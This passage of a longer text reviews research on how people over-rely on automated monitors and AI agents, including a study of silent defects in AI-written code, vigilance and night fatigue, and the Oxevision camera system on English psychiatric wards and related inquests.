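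People sharing a night watch with a monitor rely mostly on its silence. The monitor in the earlier example has about 99 silent minutes for every alert. Its silence is also far more reliable than its alerts, since only about one silent minute in 480,000 contains a missed event, while nearly all the alerts are false.

The same person can therefore reasonably distrust a machine's alerts and trust its silence. Lowering the alarm threshold makes the alerts less reliable and the silence more reliable. Asking watchkeepers how much they "trust the system" combines both kinds of trust in one answer.

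A monitor's silence is also harder to learn from than an alert. Someone who gets up for a false alarm finds out within a minute that the monitor was wrong. If the monitor misses something, the watchkeeper may not find out until morning, if at all, and meanwhile the quiet night looks like further proof that the monitor works. After an alert, the watchkeeper also knows where and when to look, whereas checking a silence means looking at everything.

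### Steady reliability and divided attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence of complacency in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people worked through four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer, steering by hand and managing the fuel while an automatic routine, not an AI system, checked for malfunctions. They also had to notice any malfunction that the routine missed.

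The routine's reliability stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, those whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine varied.

That is awkward for people who design monitors, since steady performance is normally a selling point. The steady group also included people whose routine was consistently poor, so high reliability can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people stop checking once a machine becomes predictable.

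When watching for malfunctions was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. So the problem arose when they had other things to do, as people usually do on a night watch. A nurse who does paperwork until a monitor sounds is much more like the participants with three tasks than those with one. But we can't tell from half-hour sessions how well a person with nothing else to do would detect failures over eight hours.

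### Missing what the machine misses

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured omission and commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the study as a basic flight simulation with 80 student volunteers, half of whom had a computerised aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

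The students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick. They also pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map or when gauges entered a red zone. Eight trials of a little over eight minutes each included 100 such events in total. The aid, a scripted program and not AI, announced events and told the student what to do. It gave no prompt for six events and a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

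The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

Even so, the aid helped overall. The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly. For the six unannounced events, any response counted as correct. The unaided figure for the wrong instructions is calculated by subtraction from Skitka's other averages.

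| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 for which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students responded correctly to about 11 more ordinary events and about six fewer of the events it got wrong. That is a net gain if all events matter equally, but the aid would have done more harm than good if the events it got wrong mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as the others. On a real watch they might well matter more, because a machine is likely to fail on unusual events, and some of those are dangerous.

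The students underestimated how often the aid announced events. They put the figure at about 81%, when it was 94%. So people can rely too much on a machine while underrating it, and telling them its true reliability might not help. It is less clear whether distrust protected anyone. In Skitka's table of correlations, the students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but the accompanying text gives the opposite relationship.

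### Why people follow wrong advice

According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), a commission error can happen in at least three ways. A person may not check the advice. They may check it, find that the evidence contradicts it, and decide to believe the machine anyway. Or they may look at the contradicting evidence without taking it in, as people do when they look straight at their keys and fail to see them.

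Not checking seems to be the most common form of over-reliance. In earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues review, participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated diagnostic aid. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one experiment and 75% in another. Most of them had not looked at all the readings needed to check the diagnosis, but a minority had and followed it anyway. Participants who had never seen the aid fail in training were more likely to skip the checks.

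The evidence is mixed on whether people check less as the machine does more. Manzey and colleagues cite a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was. In another study they cite, participants checked more when the machine would act unless they vetoed it. Manzey's own team tested three aids on 56 engineering students. One only diagnosed faults, another also listed what to do, and a third carried out the repair once the student had approved it. Complacency and automation bias appeared with all three aids.

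Sometimes a machine makes people perform worse even though they don't rely on it. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marked suspicious areas on breast X-rays, a forerunner of today's AI readers. It helped some readers with some cases and led some readers, including ones who said they mistrusted it, to make mistakes on others. One possible reason is that a reader who has to explain away several false marks has less time to search the rest of the image. A ward monitor that sounds all night could take up a nurse's time in the same way. The nurse would miss things because of the machine, but it would be misleading to call that over-reliance.

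### Overseeing AI agents

AI agents, which carry out whole tasks by themselves, raise the same problem in a newer form. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made it fail the automatic checks in another two, and had a silent defect in the remaining two, meaning that it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

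Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They were nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so asking watchkeepers whether they are sure would be a poor way to detect over-reliance.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required checks, but what they did often could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Running the supplied example again might not have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the problem in 30 of those cases and fixed it in 26.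 They fixed the defect in two other cases without a targeted test.

A passed check, like a monitor's silence, means only that the machine detected none of the faults it checks for. One participant told the researchers, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." A night engineer who glances at a dashboard of green lights could make the same assumption, and glancing more often wouldn't reveal a fault that the dashboard doesn't measure.

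Seeing the agent fail may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures affected people's behaviour more strongly than good experience with it did. The two findings are compatible if failures have a large effect that wears off.

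It is hard to say how much of this was over-reliance. Participants fixed only 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another, so some defects were harder to find. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, whereas experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Dissanayake and colleagues did not have anyone review the same code without believing that an AI had written it, so lack of skill is difficult to distinguish from too much trust.

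### The arithmetic of two watchers

Employers often justify keeping a person beside an AI monitor by saying that each will catch what the other misses. Suppose the machine misses 5% of events and a person watching alone misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both will miss 1% of events (5% × 20%).

The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses, given that the machine has missed)

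If the machine misses 5% of events and the person misses 20%, together they miss 5% × 20% = 1%, provided the person is just as good at catching the events the machine misses as at catching any others. If the person has come to trust the machine and catches only 30% of the events it misses, together they miss 5% × 70% = 3.5%, three and a half times as many.

A catch rate of 30% is low but plausible. Skitka's students responded to 59% of the events that the aid failed to announce, based on the averages in the results, though the figure is 65% in the discussion. Dissanayake's participants fixed 39% of the silent defects.

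Independence can break down because of trust, but also because some events are hard for both the machine and the person, such as a small unlit boat in rain. Suppose a person with no machine would catch only half of the events this machine misses. The pair would then miss 2.5% even if the person watched as hard as ever, and trust would account for only the remaining percentage point of the 3.5%.

Here are the results for 1,000 real events. Except in the last row, someone acts on every correct alert.

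| Who is watching | Events missed |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 200 |
| The machine alone | 50 |
| Both, with independent misses | 10 |
| Both, when they find the same events hard | 25 |
| Both, when the person also trusts the machine too much | 35 |
| Both, with independent misses, but the person dismisses one correct alert in ten | 105 |

An over-reliant person and a machine together still miss far fewer events than the person would alone, and somewhat fewer than the machine would alone, but the person adds much less than planners assume. If they base staffing on a miss rate of 1% when the real rate is 3.5%, they may wrongly decide that an extra lookout or a second sensor is unnecessary.

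In the last row, the machine correctly flags 950 of the 1,000 events, so a watchkeeper who dismisses a tenth of those alerts misses 95 events. Shared difficulty and too much trust together add 25 missed events. A hospital that worries only about over-reliance could easily overlook the larger problem of staff dismissing correct alerts.

### Slackening beside a machine

People often try less hard when someone else shares the task, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

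Some evidence suggests that a machine can have a similar effect. After the flight simulation, Skitka asked the students whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly tended to make more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But because they answered afterward, students who knew they had done badly may have been more willing to shift some of the responsibility to the machine.

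In a further experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, all using the same kind of unreliable aid, and found no significant difference in omission or commission errors. On average they missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, or about 31%. If each member of a pair had missed 31% independently, the pair would have missed about 10%, or 0.6 events.

Slackening may not fully explain the result, because the pilot in each pair did all the steering and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot had to work through 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the instruments. The result is still consistent with the ships described earlier, where a second person on the bridge could be busy elsewhere or have little influence on the one in charge.

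Someone can also search just as hard but need more evidence before acting. In the breast X-ray study, Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a reader who would normally recall a patient over a slightly suspicious mark might wait to see whether the software flags it too. On a ward, a nurse with a vague worry about a patient might call the doctor late because the monitor hasn't raised an alert, even though the nurse missed nothing.

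### When rare checking is the best strategy

Some researchers object to the idea of complacency. "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator," Moray and Inagaki wrote in 2000, in a passage reprinted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*. They argued that a person with several things to watch should look least often at the ones that rarely fail. Someone who does this perfectly will still miss an occasional failure, so a missed failure doesn't prove that they checked too little.

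A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that a monitor occasionally stops working without giving any sign, and that the watchkeeper tests it every *T* hours. Each test costs *c*, failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, and each hour of undetected failure costs *h*. A failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average, so the total cost per hour is

*c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2

This is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/λ*h*).

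If the monitor fails once in 100 eight-hour nights, or 800 hours, and an hour of undetected failure is 100 times as bad as running a test, the best interval between tests is four hours. If it fails a quarter as often, the best interval is eight hours, or one test a night. A watchkeeper who follows the four-hour schedule will still take two hours on average to discover a failure, and sometimes nearly four. An investigator who knew only that a failure had gone undetected for three hours could not tell whether the watchkeeper had been careless.

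The objection is right about what a missed failure proves, but it doesn't excuse every missed failure. On the Royal Majesty, comparing the GPS with the independent radio system would have taken very little effort, the possible loss was enormous, and the officers had more than 33 hours to do it. No plausible values for *c* and *h* would make it best to wait that long between checks.

Over-reliance is harder to judge in experiments. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* worked out the best checking strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task and compared it with data from an earlier experiment. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently than the others, but they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less so. In that model, unlike in the formula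 above, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. What counts as too little checking can therefore depend on how the researcher sets the penalties in the model.

Alberdi and colleagues report a related argument by Wickens and Dixon that people often know a machine is unreliable but depend on it anyway to save attention for other tasks. Skitka's results fit only part of this argument. The students knew the aid was imperfect. But if they were saving attention for the joystick task, they should have done better at it than the students without the aid, and they did not do significantly better. They also reported making the same effort as those students. They may have saved attention without using it for anything useful.

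The stakes also matter. One of Dissanayake's participants said the programming tasks "felt low stakes" and hadn't seemed worth much effort. That was a reasonable decision when mistakes in the laboratory would harm nobody, but we can infer little from it about what the same person would do with a patient.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of over-reliance has to use the same events with and without the machine, as Skitka did with events the machine didn't announce. Otherwise, there is no way to tell whether people missed an event because they trusted the machine or because the event was hard to spot. People also need to have the same other work in both conditions, since Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency only when people had several tasks.

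A measure of over-reliance should count checks as well as misses. In the simulation that Manzey and colleagues used, each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers could therefore tell who had opened the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, but not whether they had taken them in. Counting every click or glance would overstate how well people check, because many of the checks in Dissanayake's study could never have found the defect.

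To meet Moray and Inagaki's objection, the researchers would have to decide before the test how much checking is enough. They would need to give a numerical weight to a miss, a false alarm and a minute of the watchkeeper's time, tell the participants those weights, and use them to work out the best checking schedule. Participants are complacent if they check less often than that schedule requires, regardless of whether they miss a failure.

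Experiments have the most trouble reproducing how rarely a good monitor fails. Skitka's aid went wrong 12 times in about 67 minutes, or once every five or six minutes. The monitor in the earlier example misses an event once in 1,000 nights. A watchkeeper could work with it for years without seeing it miss anything, and might by then have stopped checking. Researchers can make failures more common by planting harmless ones, but if they plant too many, people will start to expect them and check more than they normally would. None of these experiments lasted close to a whole night, so they can't show whether people who check well for an hour still do so at four in the morning.

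## Whether people rely on machines more at night

Many people assume that tired people rely more on machines. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a decision-support system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* also lists fatigue among the factors that worsen complacency.

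When researchers kept people up all night with an automated aid, the participants checked it more. It was reasonable to expect the opposite, because in the earlier formula for when a check is worth making, tiredness makes a check harder (raising *c*) and less likely to succeed (lowering *d*).

### How attention fades during a watch

Research on sustained attention, or vigilance, began with a problem on military watches. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was asked to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes the test he devised. For two hours, people watched a pointer move in small steps around a blank clock face and responded whenever it made a double-length step. Their detection rate fell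 by about 10% in the first half hour, then declined more slowly.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed Mackworth's experiments. In those experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that writing "keep a sharp lookout" in a ship's night orders may not help.

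Researchers still disagree about what exactly gets worse. A person on watch can be treated like a monitor with a threshold. The person might start to demand more evidence before reporting anything, or might become less able to tell signals from non-signals. The usual measure of that ability is

*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. The person might also simply stop looking for part of the time. Suppose that someone's detection rate falls from 85% to 70% during a watch. Each explanation predicts a different false-alarm rate.

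| What has happened | Signals detected | False-alarm rate | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 85% | 5% | 2.7 |
| The person demands more evidence | 70% | 1.6% | 2.7 |
| The person tells signals apart less well | 70% | 5% | 2.2 |
| The person isn't looking for 18% of the time | 70% | 4.1% | 2.3 |

The last two rows are nearly the same, so it is hard to tell from the results alone whether someone saw poorly or wasn't looking. Klein and Feltmate think such inattention may account for some of the apparent loss of sensitivity. Lowering the threshold for calling the master might help an officer who is reluctant to report a doubtful light, but it does nothing for one who has stopped looking out of the window.

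Rare signals are also harder to catch. In an experiment from the 1960s that Klein and Feltmate review, people looked for an oversized disk in a row of six. They detected a smaller share of the oversized disks when 2% of the rows contained one than when 36% did. On most night watches, far fewer than 2% of moments contain a real event.

These effects occur in people who have slept, and sleep loss adds to them. *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance* (Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, 2015) summarises a meta-analysis which found that sleep loss impaired performance about three times as much during the body's night as during its day. It also impaired simple watching and reaction tasks considerably more than complex ones, which is a concern for a watchkeeper whose job is mostly to look at a quiet screen or a dark sea.

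### Twenty hours awake with an automated aid

In a study published in 2011, Manzey's team in Berlin tested people by day and at night on the simulated life-support system from its other experiments. Thirty-two engineering students each worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 to 8 a.m., a week apart. They got up at 8 a.m. before each session, so they had been awake for 20 hours when the night session began. Half did the night session first.

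Whenever something in the system failed, a master alarm came on and an automated aid, which was not AI, displayed a diagnosis. For half the students, the aid also carried out the whole repair once they approved it. As in the earlier experiments, students had to click on readings to check a diagnosis. As side tasks, they acknowledged an icon whenever it appeared and recorded the carbon dioxide level every minute. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, and the aid was off in the first and last.

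The aid correctly diagnosed 36 faults in a row over the two sessions, then got one wrong near the end of the second. Half the students met this error by day and half at night. The researchers had warned them all that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Share of the necessary readings they checked | 92% | 97% |
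| Time from the alarm to the first repair order | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Self-rated sleepiness, from 1 to 7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |

The first row is based on a single decision by each student. If the hour made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 4% of the time. The checking figures make the result more convincing because they cover many faults. Checking also seems to have protected people. Among the students who encountered the error during the day, the seven who followed it had opened an average of 61.5% of the readings they needed, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them.

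This care had drawbacks for the night students, who found the work more of an effort and took longer and longer to acknowledge the icon as the session went on, even while the aid was helping them. Those with the more automated aid repaired faults as quickly at night as by day, but when the aid was switched off for the last block, they slowed down much more at night than by day. The students whose aid only gave a diagnosis showed no such extra slowing at night. A machine that does most of the work may therefore hide how tired its operator is until the machine stops working.

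Manzey's team suggests that the students knew they were impaired and tried to guard against mistakes. It also suggests that checking may have helped them stay awake by giving them something to do. If the second explanation is right, the effect might depend on having readings to click on, and an officer who can check only by looking out into the dark would get less help from it.

### Five in the morning without a night awake

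The Berlin study did not separate the effects of sleep loss from those of the time of night. Clegg and colleagues tried to do so by training people around midday and bringing them back two or three days later, for one session at 5 a.m. and another at 5 p.m. Nobody had to stay up all night, but participants had presumably slept less than usual before the 5 a.m. session.

In one of the sessions, 49 participants ran the same life-support simulation, again with a non-AI aid. The 5 a.m. group checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the 5 p.m. group. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time, the 5 a.m. group also took more steps to verify it than they had for correct advice. The 5 p.m. group treated the wrong advice like the correct advice.

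But the extra checking didn't lead to better repairs. Participants got 89% of repair orders right when the aid's advice was correct but only 17% when its diagnosis was wrong, and the time of day made no significant difference. When the aid later stopped giving advice, accuracy recovered to 66%, so participants could often work out a fault for themselves when they weren't shown a wrong answer.

In Berlin, 24 of the 32 students rejected the wrong diagnosis. Training is one likely reason for the gap between them and Clegg's participants, since opening the right readings only helps people who understand them. The Berlin students practised for four hours and then had to pass a test, while Clegg's participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on a slide presentation and five minutes practising.

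In the other session, participants had to keep a marker on target, manage fuel, answer radio messages, and watch some lights and scales at the same time. One signal was a red light that they had ten seconds to click on, with no separate alarm to draw their attention to it. They caught it 85% of the time at 5 p.m. and 64% at 5 a.m., but the difference appeared only when the tracking task was hard.

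This was the one clear drop among many measures, so it could be a fluke. I would still take it seriously, because it is the kind of dull, low-priority watching that the meta-analysis found most vulnerable to lost sleep. In the life-support simulation, by contrast, a master alarm signalled each fault, and people took their first step towards a diagnosis about as quickly at 5 a.m. (6.7 seconds) as at 5 p.m. (6.8 seconds).

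### Later studies of tired people and automated aids

The closest later study is *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025). Its participants, 36 military personnel, were kept awake for about 24 hours and searched sonar images of the sea floor for threats. A simulated aid, built to perform like the machine-learning systems now in use, circled likely targets, and participants accepted or rejected each one.

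| | Rested | Half past midnight | 7 a.m., after a night awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cues accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct cues rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Trust in the aid, from 1 to 7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Confidence in their own false alarms, from 1 to 5 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

As people got more tired, they trusted the aid less and did not accept more wrong cues. But they became surer of their own false alarms, so a tired watchkeeper's confidence is a poor guide to whether an alert is real. Because the night sessions always came last, practice may have hidden some of the harm from fatigue. The study also can't establish whether the aid helped at night, because nobody searched without it then.

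Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, tested fatigue from long, dull work rather than lost sleep. For two hours, 131 students supervised four simulated drones with an aid that was right either 60% or 86.7% of the time. As they tired, the students agreed with the aid less on the harder task, telling enemy tanks from friendly ones, although the researchers had expected them to agree with it more. They also left more pictures unexamined after the first 45 minutes. Wohleber's team suggests that judging the aid's advice had become an extra task, so the students stopped doing it. Such disuse is no safer than over-reliance when the aid is usually right.

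*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a US Army study by Wilson, Long and colleagues, found that the most fatigued drone operators trusted an accurate aid more, and an inaccurate aid less, than the other operators did. This is weak evidence because the study split 22 operators across two aids and three levels of fatigue, an average of fewer than four people per group.

Studies of real AI aids come closer to hospital work, but they took place by day or tested something other than tiredness. For example, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathology participants moved towards an AI's advice, and the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when they were short of time. Night staff with more patients each may well be short of time too, so night work could increase reliance through workload, even if sleepiness itself does not.

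*Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* covers colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas. Without AI, doctors found adenomas in 13.7% of patients early in a half-day session and 5.7% late in the session. With AI, the figures were 23.0% and 22.1%. The AI seems to have made up for the doctors' fading attention. But the comparison doesn't measure how many adenomas the doctors would have found when the AI missed them, either early or late in the session.

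Field evidence on night work is mixed. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* cites an earlier study that found more errors in reading CT scans late in the night shift. At the hospital covered by the paper itself, senior radiologists corrected their juniors' reports slightly less often at night than by day, but the difference was not significant. The night staff there had fewer reports to read per hour, worked no more than 12 hours at a stretch and had 24 hours of rest before a night shift. Such conditions may prevent much of the harm from night work, though neither finding concerns reliance on a machine.

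### What a real night adds

In both night experiments with the life-support system, a conspicuous alarm signalled every fault. Participants had to decide whether the machine's explanation was right, but they never had to detect a fault without an alert. They could therefore make commission errors by accepting a wrong explanation, but could not make omission errors, which matter most when a monitor gives no alert.

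The volunteers also had plenty to do. The Berlin students dealt with a fault about every seven minutes, and Clegg's longest block lasted 15 minutes. A ship's officer may stand a four-hour watch several nights in a row without an alarm. The volunteers also knew that researchers were testing them, and it is easier to make an extra effort for one unusual night than for a month of routine watches.

Most importantly, the participants could not doze off unnoticed. Smith's team watched them by webcam and excluded five people because it could not confirm that they had stayed awake throughout. Excluding them makes sense in an experiment on fatigue, but it removes the people who resemble the sleeping officers on BBC Marmara and Kairit.

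Driving research shows that people with little to do can get drowsy quickly. In *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues put 60 people in a simulator, where half drove and half supervised an automated car. Among those who had slept no more than five hours, half of the supervisors were at least moderately fatigued after 25 minutes, while half of the drivers took about 40 minutes to reach that level. Even after a normal night's sleep, supervisors were moderately fatigued after about 35 minutes, while the drivers' average fatigue stayed light throughout. Several supervisors closed their eyes for long periods or fell asleep.

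Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues (2021) compared manual with partly automated driving in 89 people on a Swedish motorway. Automation made them slightly sleepier on the night drives, when they were short of sleep, but had little or no effect by day. So a machine can make a tired person less watchful without making them more trusting, by leaving them with little to do.

### Checking an alert and noticing silence

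Little evidence supports the claim that tired people accept a machine's wrong advice more readily. In the Berlin study they accepted it less readily, and in the other two studies that tested people at night or after a night awake, tiredness made no clear difference. These findings apply to people who are awake, with an alert in front of them and some way to check it, and may not apply to someone the alert has just woken.

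There is much better evidence that tired people are worse at noticing an event when no alert comes, but most of it comes from research on people watching without a machine. In Clegg's experiment, for example, no aid monitored the red light. None of these studies tested what happens when an AI monitor misses something at four in the morning and the person beside it is free to doze.

A rough calculation shows how misses could rise at night without over-reliance. Take the monitor that misses 5% of events, and suppose that a person catches 85% of those misses by day and 64% at night, as with the red light. Together they would miss 7.5 events in 1,000 by day and 18 at night. If the person also slept for a quarter of the night, they would miss 26. Warning night staff against over-reliance would not reduce these extra misses.

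## Camera monitoring in place of night checks on psychiatric wards

The experiments described so far lasted a few hours and put nobody in danger. About half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run psychiatric wards, have used a camera monitor called Oxevision. Staff have worked with it for years while looking after patients who might harm themselves, and inquests have examined what staff and the system were doing when some of those patients died.

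Much of what is publicly known about camera monitoring on psychiatric wards comes from evidence to the Lampard Inquiry (2025), which is investigating the deaths of mental health inpatients in Essex between 2000 and 2023. One witness was Laura Cozens, a mental health nurse and head of patient safety at Oxehealth, which makes Oxevision and renamed itself LIO in August 2025.

### Why staff check on sleeping patients

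Every patient on these wards is under observation, meaning that staff must see them at set intervals and record it. Cozens described four usual levels: general, intermittent, within eyesight and within arm's length. The intervals vary between hospitals. In the Essex cases below, one patient was on hourly checks, another was supposed to be checked at least four times an hour, and a third had to be in sight whenever she was in her bedroom. Staff are also supposed to talk to patients during checks, because a change of mood may be the first sign of danger.

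Staff continue the checks at night and must make sure that each sleeping patient is breathing, which may mean going into the room and using a torch or turning on the light. A patient checked every 15 minutes is checked 32 times in eight hours. If each check had a one-in-ten chance of waking the patient, they would wake about three times a night on average and sleep through only about one night in 30.

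Cozens argued that waking people this often can't be therapeutic, because sleep matters so much for recovery. Her company sells the alternative, but the survey of English staff showed that nurses in general hospitals share her worry. But a dying patient can look much like a sleeping one from the doorway.

### What the camera measures

Oxevision's camera and two infrared lamps sit in a box a little over a metre long, high on the bedroom wall. The bathroom has no camera. Staff can check a patient from a fixed screen in the nurses' office or on portable tablets, without going to the room.

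Oxevision's software estimates pulse from tiny changes in skin colour with each heartbeat, and breathing from the rise and fall of the chest. This is computer vision, but Cozens's description doesn't make clear whether the software was trained on examples, so it is safer to call Oxevision closely related to AI monitors than a proven case of one.

To take a reading, a nurse selects a room and sees clear live video for up to 15 seconds. The nurse confirms that the right person is there and is lying still. The software then freezes the picture and marks the places where it will measure. The nurse checks that the marks are on the patient, because other things, such as an air mattress, can move like a breathing chest. If the software's confidence level is high enough, it displays a pulse, a breathing rate or both.

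The system displays a pulse only between 50 and 130 beats a minute, and a breathing rate only between 8 and 39 breaths a minute. It also needs a view of the patient's skin to measure the pulse. The pulse reading can therefore be blank both for a patient whose heart has slowed to 40 beats a minute and for a healthy patient under a blanket. Between these spot checks, the software calculates five-minute averages for a trend chart, but staff are not meant to monitor patients using these averages alone.

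The alerts depend on where the patient is, not on pulse or breathing, and each trust chooses which ones to use. A patient might set one off by staying near the door, leaving the bed or spending too long in the bathroom. A warning turns the room's tile on the screen amber, while an alert turns it red and plays a recorded voice. Staff can then look at up to 15 seconds of blurred video, or reset the alert. The system's log lists a reset alert as "resolved", but Cozens confirmed that this does not mean anyone went to see the patient.

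According to *A long wait for answers*, the law firm Ison Harrison's account of a later inquest, Oxevision raises no alarm if a patient stops breathing. Its silence is therefore quite different from a seizure alarm's. The system is silent whether a patient is asleep or has died quietly in bed, so silence is no evidence that the patient is alive. Only a successful reading or a visit can show that.

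### From an aid to a substitute

Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust began introducing Oxevision in April 2020. The trust's policy was that the system did not replace face-to-face observation, and the system's maker also calls it an assistive tool. But some early documents suggested that it could replace face-to-face observation.

In February 2020, Oxehealth gave the trust sample guidelines for bedroom observations, under which staff were to take a patient's vital signs with the system every 15 minutes and write them on the observation sheet. Cozens said that this was an example from the very early days and no longer the company's advice, and that hospitals decide how to use the product. In August 2020, the trust and the company listed "faster observation rounds" and fewer avoidable close observations among the benefits in a joint report on the first results.

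From late 2021 they developed a digital version of the paper observation sheet. It prompts staff when a check is due, and staff record where the patient is. If they record that the patient is in the bedroom, they can go straight from the form to the remote vital signs check. The trust intended nurses to carry the tablet from door to door, but a nurse can complete the same form without leaving the office. None of these steps included an instruction to stop going into rooms, but each made a remote check look more like a proper one.

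According to the trust's report for July 2024, staff on one ward, Grangewater, opened the camera system's vital signs check 17,550 times, or about 566 times a day. The system displayed a reading 7,884 times, or in 45% of attempts. These figures don't prove that staff were skipping visits, because several attempts may belong to one check and some patients may have needed regular physical monitoring. They do suggest that a rule of going to the room after every blank reading would save less walking than managers might hope, since it would have meant about 312 extra visits a day on that ward.

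Staff shortages gave people a reason to stay in the office. The inquiry heard part of a May 2025 report by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to patients across the NHS. Some staff told its investigators that camera systems were a safeguard when there were too few staff to observe everyone. Others feared that the technology discouraged colleagues from engaging with patients. Cozens agreed that Oxevision might not work as intended on a ward without safe staffing and thorough training.

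### Elise Sebastian: early evening, 17 April 2021

Elise Sebastian, a 16-year-old patient at the St Aubyn Centre in Colchester, went into her bedroom alone at about 18:10. Staff found her unresponsive at about 18:29, and she died two days later. The coroner's report cites Oxevision's images for both times (Hayes (2026), in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*). Coroners in England must write such a report when an inquest reveals a risk of further deaths.

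Staff should have kept Elise in sight the whole time she was in her room. The ward's log recorded her in the communal area at every ten-minute check from 17:30 to 18:20, but Hayes found that staff had falsified the log.

What the alarm did is less clear. The ward was piloting Oxevision, the WiFi was unreliable, and some staff had no training in the system. The trust's project board wanted someone to watch the fixed screen until engineers repaired the WiFi, but nobody on the ward did this. BBC News' *Alert muted before teen died at unit, inquest told* reported evidence that staff had muted an alert and left Elise alone for 28 minutes. Hayes's later report puts the time at about 19 minutes and records that witnesses disagreed about whether staff could mute the office screen. A doctor had turned the screen's volume down on an unrelated occasion.

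The jury found that neglect contributed to Elise's death, and cited poor staffing, falsified records and her access to an isolated bedroom. The person assigned to observations had about 66 to make in an hour, or one every 55 seconds. Hayes criticised the way the trust introduced Oxevision, but did not conclude that staff had relied on it instead of watching her. Her death is therefore weak evidence of over-reliance. If anything, people used the machine's record too little, since the trust's investigators missed the false entries even though the image times were available.

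### Morgan-Rose Hart: afternoon, 6 July 2022

Morgan-Rose Hart, who was 18, was on hourly checks at the Derwent Centre in Harlow. Staff last saw her in person at 14:06. That afternoon Oxevision raised an alert because she had been in her bathroom for more than three minutes, the limit after which the trust required staff to go and look. At 15:31 someone reset the alert on the office screen, but nobody went to check on her.

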